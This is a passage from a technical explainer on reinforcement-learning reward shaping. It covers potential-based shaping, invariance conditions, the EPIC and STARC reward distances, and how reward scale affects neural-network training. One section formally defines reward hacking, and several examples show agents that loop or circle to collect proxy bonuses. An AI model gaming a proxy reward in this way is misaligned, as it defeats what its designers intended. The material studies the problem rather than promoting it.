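which is a constant. To add c to every reward, we can choose k = −c/(1 − γ). In a continuing task the theorem applies and the shift is safe, as the direct calculation showed.

In an episodic task the terminal potential has to be zero, so the last step receives −k instead of −(1 − γ)k. The change is then no longer a constant shift. Code that adds c to the last step as well leaves the potential k on the terminal state, and the total that it adds to an episode of T steps is

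−k + γᵀk = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

This matches the direct calculation, so a constant shift fails in episodic tasks because it breaks the terminal rule.

At γ = 1, a constant potential produces no shift in the rewards. A potential that grows by c every time step shifts each reward by c, but the terminal rule subtracts the total at the end. An undiscounted robot that received +1 per step in a maze would lose all those points on escaping, so it would have no reason to linger.

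### Potentials that change during training

A potential that depends on the time is legitimate more generally. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the optimal policies survive shaping of the form

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent leaves s and reaches s′. The sum still telescopes, since the number that the agent receives on reaching a state is the number it gives back on leaving. Forbes and colleagues add that, unlike fixed potentials, changing ones have no equivalent choice of initial values.

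The proof still holds if the potential changes over time, as long as the same value is used when the agent enters a state and when it leaves. Suppose the agent enters a state while its potential is 10, and an update lowers the potential to 4 before the agent leaves. If the code adds 10 on arrival and subtracts 4 on departure, 6 points remain in the return, ignoring discounting. The correct reward on arrival uses the updated potential, so that the code adds 4 and later subtracts 4.

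Modern agents make this harder because they learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they reuse. The shaping rewards in the buffer may come from several versions of the potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists replay buffers, reward normalisation and critics that learn from their own estimates among the features of current systems that put the classical guarantees in question. A critic's correct values are Q − Φ, so they change whenever Φ does, even if the task and the policy stay the same.

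### Advice about actions

A designer may know that a certain action is good without being able to rate the states it leads to. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore proposed potentials for pairs of states and actions in 2003:

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The intermediate terms cancel as before, but the term left at the start is now −Φ(s, a). The optimal action values become

Q⋆′(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

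and the amount subtracted differs between actions. The agent can no longer pick the action with the highest learned value. Suppose we advise the agent in the two-route game to take B, with a potential of 15 for choosing B and 0 for choosing A. The learned values are 30 for A and 25 for B, so a naive agent takes A precisely because we recommended B. To get the right choice, it has to add the potentials back before comparing, which restores 30 and 40. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this form of shaping valid and more expressive than potentials over states. That is right only with the correction.

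The reward for a step also depends on the next action a′, which ordinary reward functions don't include. Both difficulties affected a 2015 method by Harutyunyan and colleagues, which tried to preserve the optimal policy by converting an arbitrary shaping reward into one based on a potential that depends on both action and time. In 2022 Behboudian and colleagues proved that the method doesn't always preserve the optimal policy. According to Forbes and colleagues' summary of the result, the first action of an episode is still optimal, but later ones may not be. Behboudian and colleagues proposed gradually reducing the weight of the shaping reward to zero instead. This restores the original objective by the end of training, but the agent loses the guidance for part of it.

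Exploration bonuses fit the theorem even less well. A typical bonus rewards the agent for reaching states it has seldom visited or can't predict, so it depends on the agent's whole history. Forbes and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent with such a bonus kept watching a screen of flashing random images, which never become predictable. Their method converts these bonuses into a potential-based form for episodic tasks, as long as they don't depend on future actions. This condition excludes most "empowerment" bonuses, which reward an agent for keeping many future options open. The method prevented agents from settling on a suboptimal policy in the DoorKey grid world and a cliff-walking task.

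### Potentials from vision and language models

Because even a bad potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, a designer might let another AI model supply it. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) give a small vision-language model pairs of images from a robot task and a description of the goal, and ask it which image is better. They train a second model to predict these preferences and turn its score into a potential between 0 and 0.9. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the shaped reward there is still positive after the agent's potential is subtracted.

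An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, used a preference model of this kind directly as the reward, so errors in the labels could change what the robot learned to do. When used as a potential, the same model can mislead the agent during learning but doesn't change the optimal policy. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero at terminal states. They also recompute the shaping rewards in the replay buffer whenever they retrain the model, so that all stored steps use the same potential.

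Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, make a similar argument for language models. Their model splits a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress towards the current one. They conclude that these scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the optimal policies, but this requires two conditions that their implementation doesn't fully meet.

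One concerns the end of the episode. They check their result on a task with three states, where going forward twice reaches the end and gives a reward of 1, and the other action gives −0.1 and leads back to the start. At γ = 0.9, the best policy has a value of 0.9. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a shaped value of 0.71, which is the result if the terminal state keeps its potential. The terminal rule, which sets that potential to 0, would give 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. All four of their potentials still lead to the right policy, but a constant potential of −2 would not if the terminal state kept it. It would add 0.2 to every step, so moving back and forth forever would have a value of about 1.53, compared with 1.28 for going straight to the end.

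The other condition concerns the switch between subgoals. The shaping reward is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), with the old subgoal g in both terms. When the agent completes g, the next step starts from the potential for a new subgoal, so the two terms for s′ don't cancel. If the progress score drops from 1 to 0 at the switch, the agent keeps a bonus for completing the subgoal. Replanning can produce more subgoals and therefore more bonuses. Using the new subgoal in the first term would make the terms cancel, because the subgoal is part of the state on which the potential depends.

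Developers of language-model agents have also begun to use potentials for tasks such as shopping on a website, where the only reward comes at the end. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, represent a task as a graph of requirements, some of which depend on others. A language model reads each finished attempt and marks where the agent met, broke or repaired a requirement. The potential is the average credit across all requirements, with less credit for those that depend on a broken one. At each step the agent receives the change in potential as a reward, but in most configurations they clip this change to between −0.3 and +0.3.

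Clipping brings back the problem of the circling bicycle. In one of their examples with four requirements, breaking the first reduces the potential from 1 to about 0.38, if credit decays at a rate of 1 per link in the graph. Repairing it raises the potential to 0.75, and verifying it again restores the full 1. Without clipping or discounting, these changes add up to zero. With clipping they are

−0.3 + 0.3 + 0.25 = +0.25

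so an agent that breaks the requirement and then fixes it in two steps comes out ahead. Chen and colleagues recognise that clipping and discounting can break the cancellation and expressly don't claim that their reward preserves the optimal policy. Even without clipping, their shaping rewards would add up to a multiple of the final potential, which is a payment for partial progress rather than zero. They evidently accept this trade for the denser feedback, and report success rates up to 10 percentage points higher than a comparable method on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

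Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, also explicitly present their potentials as a training signal without the theorem's guarantee. They estimate the potential of a situation from the average return of all attempts that passed through it, so a useful action in a failed attempt can earn credit if other attempts succeeded from the same point. They then compare the potential differences within each situation and rescale them, instead of adding them to the reward. They also use a shaping discount separate from the return discount, and replace the terminal potential with the final reward. Each of these choices departs from the theorem's conditions.

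## What else preserves the optimum in one known environment, and how is a mismatch measured?

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment, whatever the original reward. For a single task with known transition probabilities, many more reward changes preserve it. Some of these keep almost nothing of the original reward except which action is best in each state, so they can reorder all the other policies.

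### The exact condition for one environment

Skalse and colleagues, in their work on invariance, found exactly which rewards share their optimal policies in a discounted, never-ending task with fixed dynamics (that is, fixed transition probabilities). R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if some function Ψ (psi) of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a

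with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. The average is over the next state s′.

We can read Ψ(s) as a target value for state s. The left-hand side is an action's new reward plus the discounted target of the state it leads to. This sum must equal Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal and be less than Ψ(s) for every other action.

Each state has at least one optimal action, so Ψ(s) is the maximum of the left-hand side over all actions. This is the Bellman equation for the optimal values under R₂, which has only one solution, so Ψ is the optimal value function of R₂. The actions that attain the maximum are therefore optimal under R₂. Conversely, if two rewards share their optimal actions, the optimal value function of R₂ serves as Ψ.

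This gives a way to construct every such reward. One chooses any number Ψ(s) for each state, then sets the expected reward equal to Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)] for optimal actions and anywhere below the value of this expression for other actions.

For example, take two states, X and Y, with the actions "stay" and "move" in each, and γ = 0.5. Under R₁, the best policy is to move from X to Y and stay there. For R₂, we choose the targets Ψ(X) = 10 and Ψ(Y) = 4:

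| State and action | R₁ | Q⋆ under R₁ | R₂ | R₂ + 0.5Ψ(next state) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, stay | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| X, move | 0 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Y, stay | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Y, move | 0 | 1.5 | −3 | 2 | 4 |

The two rewards look unrelated, and X is now the more valuable state, but moving to Y and staying there is still the only optimal policy. This holds as long as the reward for staying in X is below 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5. At exactly 5, staying in X would be as good as moving, and above 5 it would be better.

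In the two-route game, the condition is just that B has a higher total than A. For example, we could replace all the rewards with 2 for each of A's three steps, 7 for B's first step and 0 for B's later steps. A then totals 6 and B totals 7, so B is still optimal.

### Moving reward between possible next states

One change in this larger set, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, preserves every action value of every policy, not only the optimum. If an action can lead to several next states, we can raise the reward for reaching one and lower it for reaching another, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Action values don't change because expected returns depend only on average rewards. S′-redistribution also allows any reward on transitions that can't happen.

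The last step of version B2 pays 200 with probability 1/5 and 0 otherwise. Suppose we instead pay 0 for the less likely ending and 50 for the other. The average is still 40, so B remains the right choice, even though the agent now gets less for the less likely ending, which is the one we wanted.

If the probabilities change, the redistributed reward can lead the agent to choose the wrong action. When the probability of the lucky ending falls to 1/10, B's true value is 20, so the agent should take A. Under the redistributed reward, B is worth 45, so the agent takes B and scores 20 instead of 30. When the probability rises to 1/2, B's true value is 100, but its value under the redistributed reward is only 25, so the agent takes A and scores 30.

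Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any two sets of dynamics and any target rewards for the states and actions where they differ, some redistribution that is harmless under the first produces exactly those targets under the second. In B2, a reward of −2200 in the lucky ending and 600 in the other averages 40 when the probability of the lucky ending is 1/5, but −100 when it is 1/4. The closer the two probabilities are, the more extreme the rewards have to be, so a cap on the size of rewards would limit the damage.

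This matters most for reward learning, where an algorithm infers the reward from demonstrations or other data. Many kinds of data are equally consistent with a reward and its redistributed versions, so an algorithm may learn a reward that fits a simulator perfectly but is wrong on the real robot.

Redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the current state and action, but the optimum can still fail to transfer. Suppose the way from X to Y is blocked, so that "move" leaves the agent in X. Under R₁ the agent should stay, which gives a reward of 1 per step, because moving earns nothing. Under R₂ it should keep trying to move, because each attempt gives a reward of 8.

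### Why the safe set shrinks

The set described here is larger than the one in Ng and colleagues' theorem because the Ψ condition applies to only one reward in one environment. Their theorem concerns a term that a designer can add without knowing the dynamics or the original reward, whereas using all the freedom the Ψ condition allows requires knowing the optimal actions in advance. Skalse and Abate settled an intermediate case, in which the dynamics are fixed but the ranking of all policies must stay the same.

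| What has to survive | Dynamics | Changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The optimal policies | One known set | Any that meet the Ψ condition |
| The ranking of all policies | One known set | Positive scaling, potential-based shaping, redistribution |
| Both | Unknown | Positive scaling, potential-based shaping |

The difference between the first two rows shows up in how much each action loses compared with the best one. Under R₁, the wrong action loses 0.5 in X and 4.5 in Y. Under R₂, it loses 1 and 2. To preserve the optimum, the losses only have to be zero for the same actions. To preserve the ranking, all the losses have to change by the same factor, and here one doubles while the other falls by more than half. (Ranking arbitrary gambles over whole episodes, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, rules out redistribution as well.)

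### Hackable pairs

As the coin-toss example in the first section showed, preserving the optimum is little help to an agent that never finds it. R₁ and R₂ give another example. Under R₁, starting from X, staying there forever is worth 2 and moving back and forth between X and Y is worth 0, the lowest possible return. Under R₂, staying is worth 8 and moving back and forth is worth about 8.67, so the order is reversed.

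If we raise R₂ for moving out of Y from −3 to −1.01, the action yields 3.99, which is still below the target of 4, so the Ψ condition still holds. Going back and forth then yields a return of 9.993 under R₂, compared with an optimum of 10. An agent could therefore come within a tenth of a percent of the best training return and still have the worst possible score under R₁.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this kind of disagreement a name. Two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

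J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise they are unhackable. A tie under one reward and a strict preference under the other doesn't count as hackable.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic worth 1, a bedroom worth 1.5 and a kitchen worth 3. If the reward is simplified to 1 per room, cleaning the whole house is still the only optimal policy. But under the simplified reward, a robot that doesn't clean the whole house would prefer the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone, because they earn 2 instead of 1, even though their true value is 2.5 instead of 3. If the kitchen were worth 2, the simplified reward would never rank one set of rooms above another with a higher true value, so it would be unhackable for a robot that doesn't choose its rooms at random.

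That exception disappears if the agent can choose its action probabilities freely. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that two unhackable rewards must then either rank all policies identically or include one that gives every policy the same value. This is because expected return is a sum of the rewards, weighted by how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. If two such sums don't rise in the same direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Together with Skalse and Abate's result, this means that scaling, shaping and redistribution are the only unhackable changes in a known environment, apart from ones that make all policies tie.

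The theorem also applies if we consider only policies that are close to optimal, however small the permitted shortfall, because there is still room for small changes in every direction.

For a finite list of policies, Skalse, Howe and colleagues concluded that an unhackable reward with a different but non-trivial ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result, showing that it fails if the policies' visit frequencies all lie on one line. For example, in the two-route game, the only non-trivial alternative to the original ranking is its reverse. The paper extends the definition to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the environment. It proves that on large sets of policies, such a model also reverses the order of some pair, unless it gives exactly the right ranking or makes all policies tie.

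Hackability is a strict test, and failing it doesn't mean training will go wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues point out that a policy with a low training return and a high true return is usually harmless, because the agent is unlikely to come across it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the substitute reward and the true reward are positively correlated. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the substitute gives a lower true return than the base policy.

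### EPIC: a distance for unknown dynamics

Since few changes pass the strict test, a measure of the distance between two rewards is useful. It has to remove differences that don't affect how they rank policies before comparing them. Without this step, subtracting one reward from the other gives a large distance between R and 100R, which rank policies identically, and a small one between 0.001R and −0.001R, which rank them in opposite orders.

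Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first distance of this kind, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its first step, canonicalisation, replaces each reward with a standard version that is the same however the original was shaped:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. Shaping lowers both R(s, a, s′) and the average reward out of s by Φ(s), and the formula subtracts that average, so Φ(s) cancels. The γΦ(s′) term cancels in the same way, and the last term removes what remains.

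The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores positive scaling, so normalisation happens automatically. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

In the two-state example, with equal weight on all states, actions and possible transitions, the canonical form of R₁ is 0.25 for staying and −0.25 for moving in X, and 1.75 and −1.75 in Y. The corresponding values for R₂ are −0.375, 0.375, 0.875 and −0.875. The correlation between the two forms is about 0.85, which gives a distance of 0.27. For the version with −1.01, the distance is 0.68, almost as large as for an unrelated reward. All three rewards have the same optimal policy, so these distances reflect other differences between them.

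That sensitivity is deliberate, because the agent may later face different dynamics. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards for a small grid world that are 0.27 apart even though they have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. When the agent can slip, one of the rewards makes a detour around a "cliff" worthwhile, so the optimal policies differ.

EPIC comes with a guarantee. If an agent follows the optimal policy for R₂ instead of the one for R₁, its loss under R₁ is at most

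16K‖R₁‖D/(1 − γ)

where ‖R₁‖ measures the size of the rewards. K is large if the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the two optimal policies actually use. The bound shrinks to zero with D, but it can be very loose. For R₁ and R₂ it comes to more than 50, although returns from X range only from 0 to 3 and the actual loss is zero.

Gleave and colleagues also tested EPIC on rewards learned for a maze. Agents trained on two learned rewards, at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, had returns of about −5.5, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Agents trained on two others, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, had returns of −27 and −31. The same pattern held in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

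They then built a reward to make the method fail. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave more reward than the goal did. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.02 when measured on transitions from a randomly acting agent, which rarely reached the spot. An agent trained on this reward got a return of −30. Mixing random and expert behaviour in the coverage distribution raised the distance to 0.40.

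### STARC: a distance for known dynamics

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC's bound compares the loss with the size of the rewards. Rewards can be huge while the best and worst policies differ by very little, so a small loss may be the whole difference between them. They also prove that some pairs of rewards have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank policies identically in every environment.

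Their alternative is a family of distances for a given environment. The canonical form has to remove redistribution as well as shaping. One way to do this is to choose any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and compute

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γVπ(s′)] − Vπ(s)

where Vπ(s) is the expected return from s under π. This is how much better or worse it is to take action a once than to follow π throughout. We then divide each canonical reward by its overall size and measure the distance between the results.

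With random π, R₁ and R₂ have the same canonical forms as under EPIC, because a random choice makes both next states equally likely. Unlike EPIC, STARC gives a distance of zero between the original B2 and the redistributed version that pays 0 and 50. This is right for an agent that stays in the same game but misleading for one that will face different odds.

A STARC distance d is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. It also limits the loss from any change of policy that looks like an improvement, or at least no worse, under R₂. If J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), then

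J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × d

for some constant U that depends on the environment and the version of the distance. Unlike the EPIC bound, this covers agents that stop short of the optimum. There is a matching lower bound: some pair of policies always loses at least a fixed multiple of d, so a large distance means that a serious mistake is possible. EPIC can't offer this, and no distance that ignores the dynamics could. If the environment moved the agent to a random state whatever it did, and rewards depended only on the state, no choice of reward could do any harm.

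In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a standard version of STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. STARC is harder to estimate in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself. The distance should have been 0 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the estimate was 0.90, probably because sampling noise can only increase a distance of 0. For the opposite reward, the estimate was 1.71 instead of 2, so the estimates still ranked the rewards correctly.

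### What the distances miss in practice

EPIC's canonical form averages over transitions that may never occur, and a learned reward can be badly wrong on those. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces DARD, a distance that uses transitions closer to what the environment allows. DARD has no proven bound on the loss, and Skalse, Motwani and colleagues show that impossible transitions can still affect it.

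Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a dataset may contain only a few of the conceivable transitions. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. They add further averages to the canonical form to make it less sensitive to missing transitions. They avoid STARC because it needs a value function for each reward. Finding these can take about as much computation as training an agent, which reward distances were meant to make unnecessary.

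A recent experiment also casts doubt on using EPIC to predict results. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models wrote rewards for simulated robots and revised them over five rounds. On one set of ten tasks, the rewards were at an EPIC distance of 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But distance had almost no relation to the robots' scores, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on those tasks and +0.08 on a second set of four. Revision also didn't bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's. On the ten tasks, the distance rose significantly in 10 of 40 combinations of method and task and fell in only one.

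This doesn't contradict the maze results, where the good and bad rewards were more than 0.5 apart. The language models' rewards were much more alike, and the score for the ten tasks was the success rate, not the return under the benchmark's reward. The robots also had a limited number of training steps, so their scores depended partly on how easy each reward was to learn from. EPIC removes shaping before it compares rewards, so it can't detect differences in learning speed caused by shaping.

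## If the optimal policy is unchanged, does learning stay the same?

The guarantees for scaling and shaping cover the expected returns of policies, but not how an agent finds a good one. Hounwanou and colleagues call policy invariance "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement", and point out that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. Because training stops after a finite number of steps, a change that provably preserves the optimal policy can still determine whether the agent reaches it.

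### Shaping as a choice of starting values

For a learner that keeps its action values in a table, shaping has the same effect on updates as starting the estimates at Φ(s). Wiewiora showed this by comparing two Q-learners that go through the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards in addition to the original rewards and starts with every estimate at zero. The other receives only the original rewards and starts its estimates for each state s at Φ(s). Both learners change their estimates by the same amount at every update.

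Two updates on route A of the two-route game show how this works. Let the potential be 7 after the first step, 4 after the second and 0 at the end, with no discounting and a step size of 1/2. Suppose both learners replay a stored run of the route backwards, beginning with the last step:

| Update | With shaping, starting at 0 | Without shaping, starting at Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | Target 10 − 4 = 6, estimate goes from 0 to 3 | Target 10, estimate goes from 4 to 7 |
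| Step before it | Target 10 + 4 − 7 + 3 = 10, estimate goes from 0 to 5 | Target 10 + 7 = 17, estimate goes from 7 to 12 |

The first update adds 3 to both estimates and the second adds 5, so the two tables still differ by exactly the potentials. The general proof rests on the error that drives each update:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Counting the two potentials as part of the reward or as part of the estimates makes no difference. Φ(s) is also the same for every action in a state, so an agent that chooses by the differences between action values behaves identically in both cases. Such agents include those that always take the action with the highest estimated value, those that do so with occasional random moves, and those that use the usual softmax rule. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to related algorithms such as Sarsa, and recommends setting the starting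 values instead of adding shaping rewards.

Wiewiora warns that when an agent has to find a goal, starting values below the optimal ones can make the time to its first success grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Optimistic starting values keep that growth polynomial in deterministic environments.

### Adding a constant to the potential

Even a perfect potential can fail if it doesn't suit the agent's initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the optimal state values as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid, so the best actions earned 0 and all others earned less. A tabular Q-learner learned quickly and reliably when its estimates started at 0.01, but didn't converge within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. When estimates start at 1, every untried action looks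 better than the best one, so the agent has to try them all, often repeatedly. When they start at −1, the agent can settle on whichever mediocre action it tried first.

If all estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate only when the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. Steps towards the goal should therefore earn more than this threshold and steps away from it less. Müller and Kudenko get closer to this by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adds some amount b to the reward of every step that doesn't end the episode. They recommend

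b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − (the ordinary reward per step)

In a grid world with γ = 0.95 and no reward before the goal, b is 0.05 for estimates that start at 1 and −0.05 for estimates that start at −1. For each starting value, the agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only with the matching b, even though an adjustment of 0.05 per step does not change which policy is optimal.

The shift causes a problem at the end of an episode, where the potential has to stay at zero. When the agent lost 1 point for every step in the grid, the matching b lowered all the other potentials by about 20, so the agent earned a large bonus for running out of time. In some runs the agent learned very quickly, but in others it kept returning to a spot where an earlier episode had run out of time.

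A neural network's starting values depend on random weights, and training it on one state also changes its estimates for others. Bahrpeyma therefore cautions against assuming Wiewiora's equivalence for nonlinear function approximation, arbitrary learning rules, or policies that depend on the absolute size of the values. The constant b still affects learning. Müller and Kudenko trained Deep Q-Networks on Cart Pole, where each step earns +1, and every positive b they tried kept performance close to zero. On Mountain Car, where each step earns -1, only b = 0 and b = 1 led to reliable solutions, and b = 1, which cancels the penalty, worked best.

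### A preregistered test of shaping

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, fixed their comparisons and statistical tests before training any agents. They used two MiniGrid tasks in which the agent must cross a 9 × 9 grid to the opposite corner through the only opening in a barrier. The barrier is a wall in one task and lava in the other, and stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area around it and has no memory. It learns with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that trains a policy together with a value-estimating network called a critic.

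They compared no shaping with two potentials, both of which rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. One uses the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other the length of the shortest path around obstacles. As a control, they paid a bonus for every reduction in straight-line distance without taking anything back for moving away. The study comprised 160 runs of 3 million steps, with 10 random seeds per condition. The table gives the average success rate over the whole of training, so faster learning means a higher number:

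| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Bonus without a potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | – |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – |

In the lava task, the shortest-path potential sped up learning compared with no shaping, both with the narrower view (p = 0.007) and, only just significantly, with the wider one (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential made no clear difference in the lava task, and it significantly slowed learning in the wall task with the narrow view. Without shaping, most failures in the lava task came from agents that never found the opening. The shortest path leads through that opening, while a straight line may lead into the lava.

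All 20 runs with the plain bonus failed because the agents went round in loops. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares can earn about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, while reaching the goal earns less than 1 in task reward. This failure differs from the others in the study because the bonus can change the optimal policy.

The straight-line potential also more than doubled early deaths. During the first 500,000 steps, the share of episodes that ended in lava rose from 22.5% to 53.3% with the wide view and from 18.7% to 58.2% with the narrow one. Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat this comparison as exploratory. The deaths increased because all terminal states, including lava, have a potential of zero. Halfway to the goal, the potential is −0.5, so stepping into lava gives a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step forward gives only about 0.12. Dying is still never optimal, but an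 untrained critic's estimates don't yet account for the 0.5, so the early updates can reinforce the fatal step. Lowering the potential next to the lava didn't help, and it increases the shaping reward for stepping into the lava, whose potential stays at zero.

With the shortest-path potential, 3 of 10 runs never learned the wall task with the narrow view, although every run without shaping did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected a side effect of discounting. With a negative potential, an agent that stands still earns −(1 − γ)Φ on every step, which is a small positive reward. They added 1 to the potential so that standing still would earn a negative reward, but 2 of 10 runs still failed. They suggest that the critic may be the cause. In the shaped task it has to learn V − Φ, and here Φ depends on a position that the agent can't see.

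The study used two small grids and one configuration of PPO. The shortest-path potential used a full map, so some of its benefit may come from that extra information.

### Why reward size affects a neural network

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant doesn't change the choices of a tabular Q-learner that starts with all its value estimates at zero and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the rewards are 100 times as large, every estimate is 100 times as large after every update, so the actions are ranked the same way throughout training.

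In a neural network, the size of the rewards affects different layers differently. Suppose the network's estimate is wh, where h is a feature that the earlier layers compute and w is a weight in the last layer. With a squared-error loss, the gradients are proportional to

for w: error × h

for the earlier layers: error × w

If h is 1, w is 36 and the target is 40 (the value of route B), the error is 4 and the gradients are 4 for w and 144 for the earlier layers. Multiplying the rewards by 100 raises the target to 4000. At the same relative accuracy, w is 3600 and the error is 400, so the gradients are 400 and 1,440,000. The gradient for the earlier layers is now 10,000 times larger, even though h doesn't need to change. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) states more generally that doubling the targets quadruples the updates to the lower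 layers. Very large updates can wreck what the network has learned, while very small ones hardly train it.

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the problem on 57 Atari games. They trained Double DQN, a variant of the Deep Q-Network, in three versions and recorded the typical size of its gradients in each game:

| Version | Range of typical gradient sizes, for 95% of games |
|---|---|
| Raw rewards | More than six orders of magnitude |
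| Clipped rewards | Almost four orders of magnitude |
| Adaptive normalisation (Pop-Art) | Less than two orders of magnitude, from about 1 to 20 |

With raw rewards, any single step size is far too large for some games or far too small for others. Clipping rewards reduces the differences in scale between games but can't remove them, partly because it limits the size of each reward and not how often rewards arrive. At γ = 0.99, a game that gives 1 point at every step has values near 100, while one that gives 1 point every thousand steps has values of about 0.1.

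Pop-Art normalises the network's targets and leaves the rewards unchanged. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets Y, and trains the network to predict (Y − μ)/σ. Whenever μ or σ changes, it adjusts the last layer so that the estimates in original units stay the same. For example, if σ doubles and μ stays at zero, it halves the last layer's weights and bias. The agent converts its estimates back to original units when it computes new targets, so the training objective doesn't change.

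### Later tests of scale

Actor-critic algorithms, which include PPO, have similar trouble. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, multiplied the rewards of Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object, by constants from 0.001 to 1000. A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, scored about 0.99 out of 1 with the original rewards but only 0.002 when they were 1000 times as large. Adding Pop-Art raised the score with the larger rewards to 0.996. When the rewards were multiplied by 0.001, A2C scored close to zero with or without Pop-Art. Slow learning may not fully explain that failure, because the weight of A2C's entropy bonus stayed at 0.01 while the rewards shrank, which changes the training objective.

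PPO usually normalises the estimates that drive its policy updates, but reward size still affects its critic. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* tested PPO and three other algorithms, and found that adding 100 to every reward led to catastrophic failure in almost every combination of task and algorithm. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) suggests a possible cause. Small constant shifts strongly affected its initial PPO implementation, which put a single cap on the combined gradient of the policy and the critic. For example, with a cap of 0.5, a critic gradient of size 50 and a policy gradient of size 1, the code shrinks both gradients about a hundredfold, and the policy barely learns. After the researchers separated the two networks and their caps and retuned the algorithm, the sign of the rewards was no longer the main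 influence on performance.

Training the critic more can also help. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025), rescaling the rewards improved a basic policy-gradient algorithm when the critic got 1 or 10 update steps per round, but had no significant effect when the critic got 100.

Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest PPO test in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*. They added five stabilising techniques from the DreamerV3 agent to PPO and trained it on 57 Atari games with and without reward clipping. Without clipping, the techniques recovered most of the performance that PPO had lost. Having the critic predict a logarithmically compressed return helped by far the most. With clipping, the techniques did not generally improve performance, and ordinary PPO with clipping still did slightly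 better than the modified PPO without it.

### Why developers clip

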